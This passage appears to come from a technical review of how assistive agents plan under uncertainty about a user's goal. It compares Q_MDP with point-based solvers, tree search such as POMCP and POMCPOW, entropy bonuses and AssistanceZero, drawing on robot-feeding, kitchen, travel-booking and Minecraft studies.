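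The robot calculates its costs as if the user were about to stop giving input and let it finish alone. This is unrealistic, but it makes the costs easy to compute and prevents errors in the user model from affecting them. The robot still needs the user model to update its belief about the goal. Javdani and colleagues update this belief from the user's inputs only, because a robot that treated its own movements as evidence would become surer of whatever it already believed.

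Javdani and colleagues had several reasons for not having the robot question users. The user's inputs already distinguish between goals whenever the difference matters, since an input that suits one object and not another shifts the belief. Some goals, such as exactly where to put an object, come from a continuous range and are hard to state in words. Earlier research also suggested that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle. Without speech, the robot could gather information only by moving its hand to a place where users with different goals would push in the most different directions. It might then have to move against the user's wishes just to see how they reacted, which a robot using Q_MDP never does.

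They tested the method in three studies, in which each participant tried all the methods under comparison.

| Task | Participants analysed | Performance compared with predict-then-act | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp one of three objects | 10 | Faster, with less joystick input | Leaned towards predict-then-act, not significantly |
| Spear one of three bites of food | 22 | Faster, with less joystick input and more successes | Preferred the Q_MDP robot |
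| Wrap four boxes while the robot stamps them | 26 | No collisions, but slower overall | No significant difference |

The participants in the grasping study all had experience in robotics. They picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Although the Q_MDP robot was faster, they felt less in control of it. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (Q_MDP). One participant noticed the gain in speed but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Those who preferred predict-then-act often steered against the Q_MDP robot's movements, which suggests that its simple distance-based cost function didn't match how they wanted to reach the object.

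In the feeding study, members of the public used a two-axis joystick to position a fork above a bite of food. The arm has six degrees of freedom, so they had to switch between three control modes. The predict-then-act robot helped 31% of the time, and its prediction took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence required for it to start helping. With Q_MDP, participants finished the positioning task in an average of 18.5 seconds, and eight of the 22 never switched modes.

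The difference in preference between these two studies is probably due in large part to when the hard part of each task comes. In feeding, the hardest part is turning the fork to point downwards. This comes first and is the same for every bite, so the Q_MDP robot could help immediately. In the grasping task, the hand needed little turning until it was near an object, and by then the rival method was confident of the goal too. Averaging over goals helps most when all the goals require the same tedious work at the start.

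The feeding study also included a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite itself. It was faster still, but participants tended to rank it below steering the arm without any help. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". If the camera had misjudged a bite's position, the Q_MDP robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

In the wrapping study, the participant tied a ribbon around each box while a two-armed robot stamped the others. The predict-then-act robot picked a box once it was 50% confident of the participant's choice, then stopped watching. A third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. A collision meant that the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the participant's. Collisions occurred in 12 of the 26 trials with the fixed order, in eight with predict-then-act, and in none with Q_MDP. Participants also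 spent less time idle with Q_MDP than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62). But the task took 65.9 seconds with Q_MDP, compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order. The other two robots used a more optimised motion planner, so the delay can't be attributed directly to Q_MDP.

These studies show that averaging over goals is better than waiting for a confident prediction, at least when the goals have some steps in common. They don't measure how much Q_MDP loses by ignoring the value of gathering information, because the methods it was compared with ignored it too. For evidence about that loss, Javdani and colleagues rely on earlier work in other domains where information also arrives without the system seeking it. In that work, Q_MDP did about as well as planners that gather information deliberately.

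### Help that the user can ignore

It is also reasonable for an assistant to guess when a wrong guess does no harm. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced a model of such tasks, the helper-action MDP, which Fern and colleagues later developed further. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers help with one action, such as opening one of several doors. If that action suits the user's goal, the user accepts and the assistant earns one point. Otherwise the user ignores the offer and does something else, with no penalty. The model assumes that the user can manage alone, always recognises useful help, and is never worse off for a useless offer.

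If the assistant knew the goal, the user would accept every offer, so the assistant's regret is the number of rejected offers. Fern and colleagues prove that a short-sighted policy's expected regret is at most H(b), the entropy of the initial belief in bits. They prove this by tracking the total initial probability of the goals that remain possible.

1. The assistant discards every goal that the user's behaviour has ruled out. It offers the action that would suit the greatest weight of remaining goals.
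2. Suppose that the user rejects the offer and does something else. The true goal must then be one that suits the user's action and doesn't suit the offer.
3. If the offer suited at least half of the weight, the rejection eliminates that half. If it suited less than half, the user's action did too, because the assistant had offered the action with the most weight. Either way, at most half of the weight remains.
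4. After n rejections, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal θ is always among the remaining goals, so b(θ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means that n ≤ log₂(1/b(θ)). Averaging this limit over the goals gives H(b).

Suppose a user is cooking one of eight equally likely dishes. The entropy is 3 bits, so the user rejects at most three offers, however long the recipe is. If one dish instead has a probability of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the entropy falls to 1.92 bits. Because rejections come in whole numbers, the user then rejects no offers when cooking the favourite and at most four when cooking any other dish, for an average of at most 1.4.

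The bound also means that better planning could prevent at most H(b) rejections, since even a perfect planner can't have fewer than zero. In some tasks it would prevent far fewer. Fern and colleagues describe one in which each step splits the remaining goals evenly in two, so any assistant guesses wrong half the time. With eight goals, any assistant averages at least 1.5 rejections.

The assistant doesn't need an accurate initial belief either. If it starts from a belief b̂ when the true frequencies are b, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from b to b̂, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. An assistant that treats all eight dishes as equally likely when one is the favourite has a bound of 3 bits instead of 1.92.

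The policy in this proof is closely related to Q_MDP. If the assistant knew the goal, the user would accept every later offer, so the Q-values of two offers differ only in whether the user accepts them now. Q_MDP therefore offers whatever help the user is most likely to accept. Fern and colleagues' policy does the same with a cruder belief, which drops the goals the user has ruled out but doesn't reweight the rest. The two policies are identical if each goal leaves the user only one acceptable action at every point and the world responds the same way under every goal. Fern and colleagues prove that their policy is optimal under these conditions.

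Helper actions add no penalty of their own only if the user doesn't mind attending to them. If each rejected offer also annoys the user enough to lose c points, the expected loss can be as high as (1 + c)H(b). The loss is still small when the offer is a suggestion in the corner of a screen, but not when it is a ticket that the assistant has already bought. A travel assistant could reduce the loss by listing flights to Portland, Oregon first and letting the user scroll past them.

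Fern and colleagues tested assistants based on these ideas with 12 computer science students, who played two simple games. In the doorman game, the player crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door before each move, and the player could ignore that door and open another. The two versions of the assistant cut the number of player actions by 55% and 51%, compared with perfect play without help. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%.

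The kitchen game doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients for one of eight recipes, and the player couldn't ignore what it had done. An assistant that scored actions by Q_MDP still cut the player's work by 54%, and a modified version cut it by 64%. The designers had barred both versions from pouring ingredients because pouring can't be undone.

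The modified version estimated each Q-value by assuming that the assistant would help once and the user would then finish alone. It helped more readily than the plain Q_MDP assistant, which did nothing until it was nearly sure of the recipe, probably because of the same bias towards waiting. Assuming that it would help only once gave the modified assistant more reason to help immediately, which partly offset the effect of its other wrong assumption, that it would soon know the recipe.

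These experiments also come closer than the robot studies to measuring the value of planning for information. Fern and colleagues ran the games with simulated players and let the assistant search a few steps ahead through its possible future beliefs. In the doorman game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but increased the time to choose each action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, the search made no significant difference. Some of the doorman gain may have come from predicting future help more accurately, so 8 percentage points may overstate what the assistant had lost by not planning for information.

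The third test used 810 records of people opening or saving files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders, and a simulated user accepted a suggestion if it shortened the route. The standard Windows dialogue required an average of 2.6 clicks, and an existing prediction program required 1.37. The assistant reduced the average to 1.23 by considering folders the user had never opened and by revising its suggestions after every click. It learned about the user's destination from rejected suggestions without requiring extra clicks.

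### When the user's next action reveals the goal

So far the user has acted without thinking about what the assistant might learn. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider users who do think about it. They extend Q_MDP to two players by assuming that the assistant will know the goal after the current step, in which the user moves and the assistant responds. They also identify a class of assistance games in which this assumption is exactly true.

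In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A but one of two equally good moves for shape B. Seeing that move, ordinary inference can raise the belief in A from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), a limit they call an inference ceiling. In general, if the user's goal has k best moves and all of them are also among the m best moves for a rival goal, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

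If the initial belief in A is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the user can't get shape A. When they place a block at the side, the robot still gives B the higher probability and puts the last block on top, which completes B. When they place a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes B.

A pedagogic user chooses actions partly to teach the robot, by predicting how it will interpret them. Suppose shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns 1 point if placed correctly and loses 1 if not, and the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25. The user assumes that the robot infers goals in the ordinary way and chooses each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so it sometimes makes mistakes. The user's two moves then have the following values.

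| User's move | If the user wants A | If the user wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Place the block at the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Place the block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A user who wants B now prefers to put the block on top, because that rules out shape A and even an error-prone robot will then probably finish B correctly. A block at the side makes a mistake more likely, so only a user who wants A chooses the side.

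A pragmatic assistant interprets the user's actions as deliberate signals of this kind. When it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the user wants A and places its own block there too. Either user now gets the right shape and the full 2 points, whatever the assistant believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such an assistant corrigible, because the user can always steer it to the intended goal.

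A game is "action-separable" if pedagogic users with different goals never choose the same action and signalling the goal does not reduce the best reward that the user and robot can still achieve. The robot can then infer the goal from a single action, and the pair gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No strategy can do better, so the two-player version of Q_MDP is optimal. Once the designer has solved the game for each known goal, checking the conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and robot actions.

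The class is narrow because each goal needs at least one user action of its own, so a game with twenty goals and two possible user actions can't belong to it. If two goals share a signal, the user's action narrows the assistant's belief but doesn't identify the goal, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case for future work. They checked their results only by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

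The proof also assumes a perfectly rational user. Suppose instead that the user chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), using the values in the table. A block at the side then raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A from 0.25 to 0.86 if β is 5, but only to 0.40 if β is 1. The signal also depends on the mistakes the user expects the robot to make. With this initial belief, an ordinary robot that made no mistakes would complete B after either move, so a user who expected such a robot and wanted B would have no reason to prefer the top.

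A user who wants B but isn't trying to teach may place a block at the side half the time. When that happens, the pragmatic robot builds A by mistake. At an initial belief of 0.25, the user and robot earn 1.25 points on average, compared with 1.5 when the robot uses ordinary inference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot is still preferable because it gives the user more control. A user who learns the convention can get the pragmatic robot to build either shape, whereas the ordinary robot builds B for everyone.

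### Instructions as evidence

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies Q_MDP to goals that users express partly in language. Its assistant, CLIPS, assumes that the user has a plan for both of them and mentions only part of it. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such a plan and the commands that might summarise it. A language model then estimates how likely a user would be to phrase each command in the words CLIPS received. CLIPS combines these estimates with evidence from the user's movements and chooses the action with the lowest average cost over the possible goals.

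In one test, the user asks CLIPS to unlock a red door when there are two, only one of which leads to both of the gems the user might want. CLIPS opens that door without working out which gem the user is after. As with turning the fork, it can help without knowing the goal because one action suits every likely goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys and gems and 25 simulated household tasks. In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only language and 0.31 for one that used only the user's movements. Plans based on the rival methods took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps. CLIPS's choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with the average choices of 100 human participants.

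These tests favour Q_MDP in one respect, because CLIPS could not ask questions. It received an instruction, fixed its belief and then helped a simulated user. The results measure how well it could interpret the evidence it had, but not how much it would have gained by asking for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assistants in more uncertain settings should ask questions, and that this will require belief-space planning.

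### A test for a particular task

A designer can check whether Q_MDP is good enough for a task without solving the POMDP. The highest Q_MDP score at the initial belief is an upper bound on the value of the optimal plan. The designer can simulate the Q_MDP assistant many times, drawing goals from the initial belief and user actions from the user model, and subtract its average reward from that bound. No planner with the same model can improve on the assistant by more than this difference.

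| Version of the Portland task | Highest initial score | Average reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps browsing while the assistant waits | 9.9 | 9.46 | 0.44 |
| The assistant must ask, and hears correctly 85% of the time | 9 | 6.42 | 2.58 |
| The assistant must ask, and hears correctly 65% of the time | 9 | −8.4 | 17.4 |

If the gap is small, Q_MDP is good enough. In the first version, a perfect planner could add at most 0.44 points, and in fact it could add nothing. In a helper-action MDP, the gap for Fern and colleagues' policy is at most the entropy of the belief. The gap is zero in an action-separable game with perfectly rational players.

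A large gap doesn't prove that Q_MDP is performing badly, because the initial score may be too optimistic. In the second version, the gap is 2.58 even though the assistant is optimal. When the gap is large, the designer should simulate a few simple policies, such as acting at once, or asking one question and following the answer. If one of them earns more than Q_MDP, Q_MDP is losing at least the difference. In the third version, an assistant that books Oregon immediately earns 1 point on average, so Q_MDP is losing at least 9.4.

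The simulated users should include some who do nothing until the assistant acts. Javdani and colleagues' participants steered throughout, so a researcher who tested a robot only with people like them would never discover that it stops when nobody pushes the joystick.

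## Affordable planners that still value information

If a simple policy, such as asking once, yields more reward than Q_MDP, the designer needs a planner that accounts for the value of information. Exact planning does, but Spaan notes that it is usually feasible only for small problems. Faster planners leave out part of the exact calculation and differ in how much of that value they capture.

### Why exact planning fails at scale

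Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an assistant in a hidden-goal MDP can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

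The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. This is surprising because the same question about an ordinary POMDP with predictable effects is only NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. In a hidden-goal MDP, however, the user's choices may still be random.

The proof by Fern and colleagues turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. In the puzzle, two players take turns making variables true or false in a list of clauses, such as "x or y". The first player wins if every clause ends up true, and the second wins otherwise. Deciding whether the first player can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

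1. Each clause becomes a possible goal. The user picks one at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The assistant plays the first player. The user plays the second, but sets each variable by tossing a coin.
3. When every variable has a value, the assistant earns 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 if it is false.
4. If the first player can always win, the assistant can earn 1 every time. If not, then whatever the assistant does, some clause is false after some sequence of coin tosses, so its expected reward is below 1. Anyone who could tell whether the assistant can reach 1 could therefore solve the puzzle.

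For example, suppose the clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y". If the user sets x first, the assistant gives y the opposite value, and both clauses are true. If the assistant has to set y first, one clause depends on the coin, and the assistant's expected reward is 0.75.

The assistant can see whether the hidden clause is true yet, but this doesn't help. While it is false, the goal could be any clause that is still false, and a winning strategy has to satisfy all of those anyway.

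Fern and colleagues call these hard cases "quite pathological". The user tosses coins, so their actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. In an ordinary kitchen, a person who wants a pie takes out the flour, which gives the assistant early evidence of the goal. The theorem therefore has little bearing on such settings, although it shows that no fast method can solve every hidden-goal MDP (unless PSPACE problems are easier than almost everyone believes).

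Realistic tasks are hard mainly because they are large. Even the Portland task has more than two million possible plans with up to four questions, and a real assistant must consider many more goals, actions and replies.

### Planning for selected beliefs

An assistant never visits most of the beliefs it could hold. In the Portland task, an assistant that starts at 0.70 and follows the optimal policy can reach only six. Point-based solvers save computation by planning for a limited set of beliefs. Malik and colleagues describe the original method, point-based value iteration, which works roughly like this:

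1. Store a few beliefs and some simple plans, such as "book Oregon" and "book Maine".
2. At each stored belief, try every action. For each observation that could follow, work out the new belief and choose the stored plan that is worth most there. Keep the best plan that results.
3. Repeat step 2 to improve the plans. Then simulate the task to find more beliefs that the assistant could reach, add them to the store, and continue.

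This keeps the value of information because step 2 chooses a plan separately for each observation, as the exact calculation does. The planner misses only the plans it would have found at beliefs it didn't store. If it stores only the starting belief of 0.70, it first finds the plan "ask once, then book what you hear", worth 4.5. It then improves the plan to 5.67 by asking again if the first reply is "Maine", but can't improve it further. If it stores all six reachable beliefs, it finds the optimal plan, worth 6.42.

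Each stored value belongs to a plan the assistant could carry out, so the estimate is never too high. In the Portland task, a planner with too few beliefs therefore undervalues asking, whereas Q_MDP overvalues it.

Malik and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their version of the method. If ε is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest stored one, the error is at most

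(R_max − R_min) ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. The error therefore disappears as the stored beliefs fill the gaps. The limit is too loose to be much use as a guarantee, however. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards that range over 30 points and an ε of 0.01, it allows an error of 120 points.

SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced in 2008, is a widely used variant that concentrates on beliefs an optimal policy would reach. Solvers of this kind plan before the task begins. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* points out that even a weak device can then follow the finished policy, but the solver has to prepare for every belief that might matter. Pokharel (2024) suggests in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* that this is practical for perhaps hundreds or low thousands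 of reachable beliefs.

### Searching from the current belief

An online planner considers only what could follow from the assistant's current belief, chooses one action, and plans again after the next observation. The best-known example is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010. It builds a tree of possible futures by running many simulations:

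1. Draw a goal at random from the current belief and treat it as true for this simulation.
2. Choose the action with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Here h is the history so far, Q(h, a) is the average total reward of earlier simulations that took action a at this point, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried.
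3. Simulate the user's response under the chosen goal, and follow the branch for that response. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a new part of the tree.
4. Estimate the remaining reward by quickly playing out the rest of the task with a simple policy. Update the averages for every action on the path.

The planner doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the goals in the simulations that reach a branch are an approximate sample from the belief there. Suppose 1,000 simulations of the Portland task begin by asking. On average, the reply is "Maine" in 360 of them, and the user wants Maine in 255 of those. The planner keeps one average for each action on the "Maine" branch, so it can't book Maine in the 255 cases and Oregon in the other 105. Booking Maine averages 1.25 points, which is its true value at that belief.

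This is how POMCP preserves the value of information. If the replies were unrelated to the user's goal, both branches would contain the same mixture of goals as before the question. Asking would then lose a point and gain nothing, so POMCP would not ask, whereas Q_MDP would keep asking forever.

DESPOT, which Somani and colleagues introduced in 2013, saves computation by searching with a small set of scenarios. Each scenario specifies a hidden state and how every chance event will turn out. Scenarios that have produced the same observations share a branch, so the planner must choose one action for all of them.

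Tree search works poorly when there are many possible actions, because each one needs its own branch at every step. For this reason, *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* calls online planners "practically useless" in many of the domains it studies.

### How tree search can turn into Q_MDP

Branches in a search tree preserve the value of information only if different goals can share them. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) showed that when every simulated observation creates its own branch, the belief in each branch collapses to a single sampled state, and the planner assigns no value to gathering information.

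Suppose the travel assistant hears an unclear sound instead of a word, and its speech recogniser gives the sound a score such as 0.8317. The score can be any real number, so each simulated reply is different and starts a new branch. Ordinary POMCP then can't search beyond the first reply, because it never returns to a branch to extend it.

A common remedy, double progressive widening, limits the number of branches. The limit for observations is kNᵅ, where N is the number of times the planner has tried the action and k and α are constants. When a simulation would add a branch beyond the limit, the planner instead sends it down an existing branch and replaces its hidden state with the one stored there. This lets the tree grow deeper, but each branch still holds only the state that created it.

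In the Portland task, every branch after the question would contain either Oregon or Maine. The planner finds that booking Oregon earns 10 on an Oregon branch and booking Maine earns 10 on a Maine branch. It treats the simulated reply as a label that reveals the goal, so it values asking at −1 + 10 = 9 no matter how bad the telephone line is. This is the same as the Q_MDP score.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of POMCP-DPW converges to the Q_MDP scores when observations are continuous, so more computing time doesn't help. The proof doesn't cover POMCP-DPW itself or DESPOT, but both behaved much like Q_MDP in the experiments.

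Their two planners solve this by letting each branch hold many possible states, weighted by how likely each one is to produce the observation. POMCPOW adds another weighted state each time a simulation passes through a branch. PFT-DPW simulates whole beliefs, each represented by a fixed number of states, and 20 states were enough in their tests. *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019) later proved that a simpler planner with the same kind of weighting converges to the optimal policy.

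The weighted planners need a more detailed user model than POMCP, which needs only a simulator that produces plausible replies. To compute the weights, the model must also give the relative probability of a particular reply under each goal.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave each planner one second per decision. The table gives average rewards for three of their tasks.

| Planner | Stop at zero | Hunt a submarine | Change lanes |
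|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| Q_MDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not tested |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCP with observations grouped into bins | 61.1 | 28.0 | not tested |

In the first task, an agent on a number line earns 100 points for stopping at zero and loses 100 for stopping elsewhere. It sees its position clearly only near 10, so it should usually go there first. Q_MDP and the planners that resemble it headed straight for zero. In the second task, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but the sound alerts the target and lowers the chance of a hit to 60%. The weighted planners used the sonar when it was worthwhile, and the others generally undervalued it.

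DESPOT performed best at changing lanes, which requires no deliberate information gathering because a car can learn how other drivers behave just by driving among them. When information arrives anyway, as it does from a user who keeps steering a robot arm, searching further ahead may be a better use of planning time than representing beliefs accurately.

Grouping observations into bins worked best on the number line, where each observation is a single number. It failed in the submarine task, where each observation is a set of eight sonar readings. A planner that simulates typed replies word for word would probably have the same difficulty as one with continuous observations, because users rarely phrase an answer the same way. It would need to group replies by meaning or weight the goals on each branch.

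### Looking one answer ahead

One-step lookahead, which some language-model assistants use, requires much less computation. The assistant asks a question only if acting immediately on the answer would bring enough benefit to justify asking. It repeats this calculation after each answer.

In the original Portland task, this assistant does almost as well as the optimal one, averaging 6.35 points compared with 6.42. Unlike Q_MDP, one-step lookahead uses the real probabilities of the answers, so it never treats a useless answer as one that would reveal the goal. But it assigns no value to an answer that is useful only in combination with a later one.

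Suppose the user wants to fly to Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine, on either Friday or Saturday. The four combinations are equally likely. The right ticket earns 10 points, a ticket with the wrong city or day loses 20, and declining to book earns nothing. The assistant can ask about the city or the day. Each question loses 1 point, and the answers are always correct.

| Answers heard | Chance that the best guess is right | Value of booking | Value of the better choice, after the cost of asking |
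|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | −12.5 | 0 (decline) |
| One | 1/2 | −5 | −1 (decline) |
| Two | 1 | 10 | 8 (book) |

One answer alone has no value, because the assistant would still decline to book. An assistant that looks only one question ahead therefore declines immediately and earns 0, while one that looks two questions ahead asks both and earns 8.

Q_MDP's optimism helps here because it scores asking at 9, so the assistant asks. But any question that loses 1 point gets the same score, even one the user has already answered, so the designer needs a sensible rule for breaking ties.

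*Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* criticises an earlier method for a similar weakness. That method estimates the long-range benefits of observing something now but ignores other observations the plan will need later.

A designer can fix the Portland example by adding the combined question "Which city and which day?" to the list of actions. One-step lookahead then values the question at 10 points, against a penalty of 2 for asking it. When there are more facts, the designer has to know which ones to ask about together. If the right ticket depended on five such facts, asking about fewer than five would have no value, but asking about all five would still earn 5 points.

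### Rewarding the assistant for reducing uncertainty

A designer can also help a short-sighted planner by adding a bonus of λ points for each bit by which an observation is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief. Reducing entropy makes sense as a goal in itself when the task is to find something out, such as the position of a radio beacon, but rewarding an assistant for it changes the assistant's task.

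In the example with two cities and two days, asking the first question loses 1 point and its answer removes one bit of uncertainty, so one-step lookahead will ask it when λ is slightly above 1. After that answer, the next question is clearly worth asking even without a bonus, and the user gets the right ticket.

The same bonus makes the assistant ask whether the user prefers tea or coffee, if it thinks the two are equally likely, even on a flight that serves neither. The answer also removes one bit of uncertainty, so the assistant gains slightly more than the point it loses by asking. It will ask every irrelevant question of this kind before it books. Any λ high enough to correct the original mistake has this effect.

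Restricting the bonus to facts that affect the task stops the assistant from asking the question about drinks, but the bonus is still as large for preventing a small mistake as for preventing a disastrous one. The bonuses for successive answers add up to λ times the total fall in entropy, so the assistant is rewarded for being certain when it finishes the task, whether or not that certainty benefits the user.

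Pokharel tried using entropy to guide the search without adding it to the reward. He focused on tasks in which the planner must gather information long before using it. For example, an assistant may need to ask about the user's goal at the start of a job, many steps before the answer matters. POMCP can miss the value of such a question because few of its simulations include both the question and a good use of the reply.

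His modified planner adds a third term to the score in step 2 of POMCP:

e · ΔH / √(log N(h, a)).

ΔH is the largest fall in entropy that the planner has found after taking action a, and e is a constant. The term makes the planner more likely to explore actions that lead to information. It shrinks as the planner tries the action more often, so the ordinary rewards should determine the choice in the long run.

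The test was a maze with two identical hallways, and the agent didn't know which one it was in. At the end of the hallway, it had to turn towards a prize or a trap. It gained 100 points for reaching the prize and lost 100 for reaching the trap, and their positions were swapped between the hallways. A side corridor led to a spot where the agent could tell which hallway it was in. The agent lost 1 point for each step.

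| Version of the maze | POMCP, total reward | POMCP with the entropy term, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short hallways | 4.9 | 82.4 |
| Short hallways, starting one step from the informative spot | −36.0 | 89.9 |
| Longer hallways | 12.6 | 52.7 |

In the standard short hallways, ordinary POMCP never entered the side corridor, so it had to guess at the end. The modified planner almost always entered it and came close to the best possible total of 88.

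It did less well in the longer hallways, where the best possible total was 86. The agent usually found out where it was but took many unnecessary steps. Both planners used discounting when they valued their plans, and the entropy term lowered the discounted total from 5.5 with ordinary POMCP to −0.1. The best possible discounted total was 38.5.

Pokharel attributes similar unnecessary steps in the short hallways to imperfect tuning, but the entropy term also shrinks very slowly. He set e to 500. With natural logarithms, learning which of two equally likely hallways the agent is in adds about 130 points to an action's score after 1,000 tries and 93 after a million, compared with 100 for the prize. A planner with limited time may therefore keep favouring information after it should have switched to the prize.

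### A faster update for assistance games

The planners described so far treat the user as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the user plans too, and the number of rules that a coordinator could give the user grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik and colleagues avoid listing these rules by working out how the user would respond to each plan the robot might follow.

A robot plan consists of an action a_R now and a follow-up plan for each action a_H that the user might take. Suppose that the planner has already calculated the value V(s′, θ; a_H) of each follow-up plan, for every next state s′ and goal θ. A user who wants θ can then value their own action as

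Q_H(a_H) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) V(s′, θ; a_H), summed over the next states s′.

A rational user who knows θ takes the action with the highest value for that goal, so the planner can find the user's best action separately for each goal. With 10 user actions and 20 goals, it compares 200 values for each robot plan instead of considering all 10²⁰ rules that assign an action to each goal. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal, so this shortcut keeps the full value of information.

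The user doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The planner can assign a probability to each action the user might take, rather than assume the user takes the best one, as long as the probabilities depend on the Q-values. For example, they can be proportional to exp(β Q_H), where a higher β means the user makes fewer mistakes.

They tested the method on a simulated kitchen in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and two possible recipes, the standard exact method took 4.4 seconds and theirs took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved six in about 0.3 seconds.

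The same idea also improved tree search. With four recipes and four ingredients, and a reward of 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise, ordinary POMCP averaged 0.43 after 30,000 simulations, and the adapted version averaged 0.63.

The solutions included signals that nobody had programmed. In one case, a user who wants soup adds tomatoes, while a user who wants a sandwich waits one turn. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the user doesn't want soup, and so make the right meal every time.

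This success depends on the user giving the signals. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the user acted as a teacher. When the user acted as if alone, the figure was about 70% for a rational user and 40% for one who made mistakes.

### AssistanceZero

Malik and colleagues' planner still has to consider every goal separately. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to list. A user and an assistant build a house together, but only the user sees the plan. They build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1.

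The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so it learns about the house mainly by watching the user build. Some work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the final design, while decorations require much more.

The assistant, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero is given the rules and can check who has won, but AssistanceZero isn't told what the user will do next or which blocks will earn points, so its network has to predict both. The network takes the history of the game and outputs promising assistant actions, the expected future reward, the user's likely next action, and the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.

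The search uses these outputs as follows.

1. It chooses an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends.
2. It draws a user action from the network's predictions and adds both actions to the simulated history.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. When it reaches a new history, it uses the network's estimate of future reward, and then updates the averages for the actions that led there.

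This search doesn't turn into Q_MDP, even if every branch is new, because it never treats one house as the true goal. At each simulated history, the network makes a new prediction that still includes the remaining uncertainty. If those predictions are good, the planner can account for what the user's next actions would reveal.

During training, AssistanceZero plays with a simulated user, and its network learns from the results to predict the true house and the user's actions, estimate the rewards that followed, and recommend the actions that the search selected. Laidlaw and colleagues had to correct the network's bias towards houses it had seen recently. Without that correction, the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18%.

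The first experiment compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without searching ahead. The simulated user imitated human players, and the test houses were new to the assistants.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
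| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO could easily build a house when it knew the design. When it didn't, it learned early in training that placing blocks usually lost points, so it built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think it struggled because it had to use the same noisy rewards to learn both how to predict the goal and how to act on its predictions. AssistanceZero learns these two skills separately.

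The finished assistant did equally well without the search, following only the network's recommendations, so the computationally heavy search is needed only during training. However, a version whose network could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing useful.

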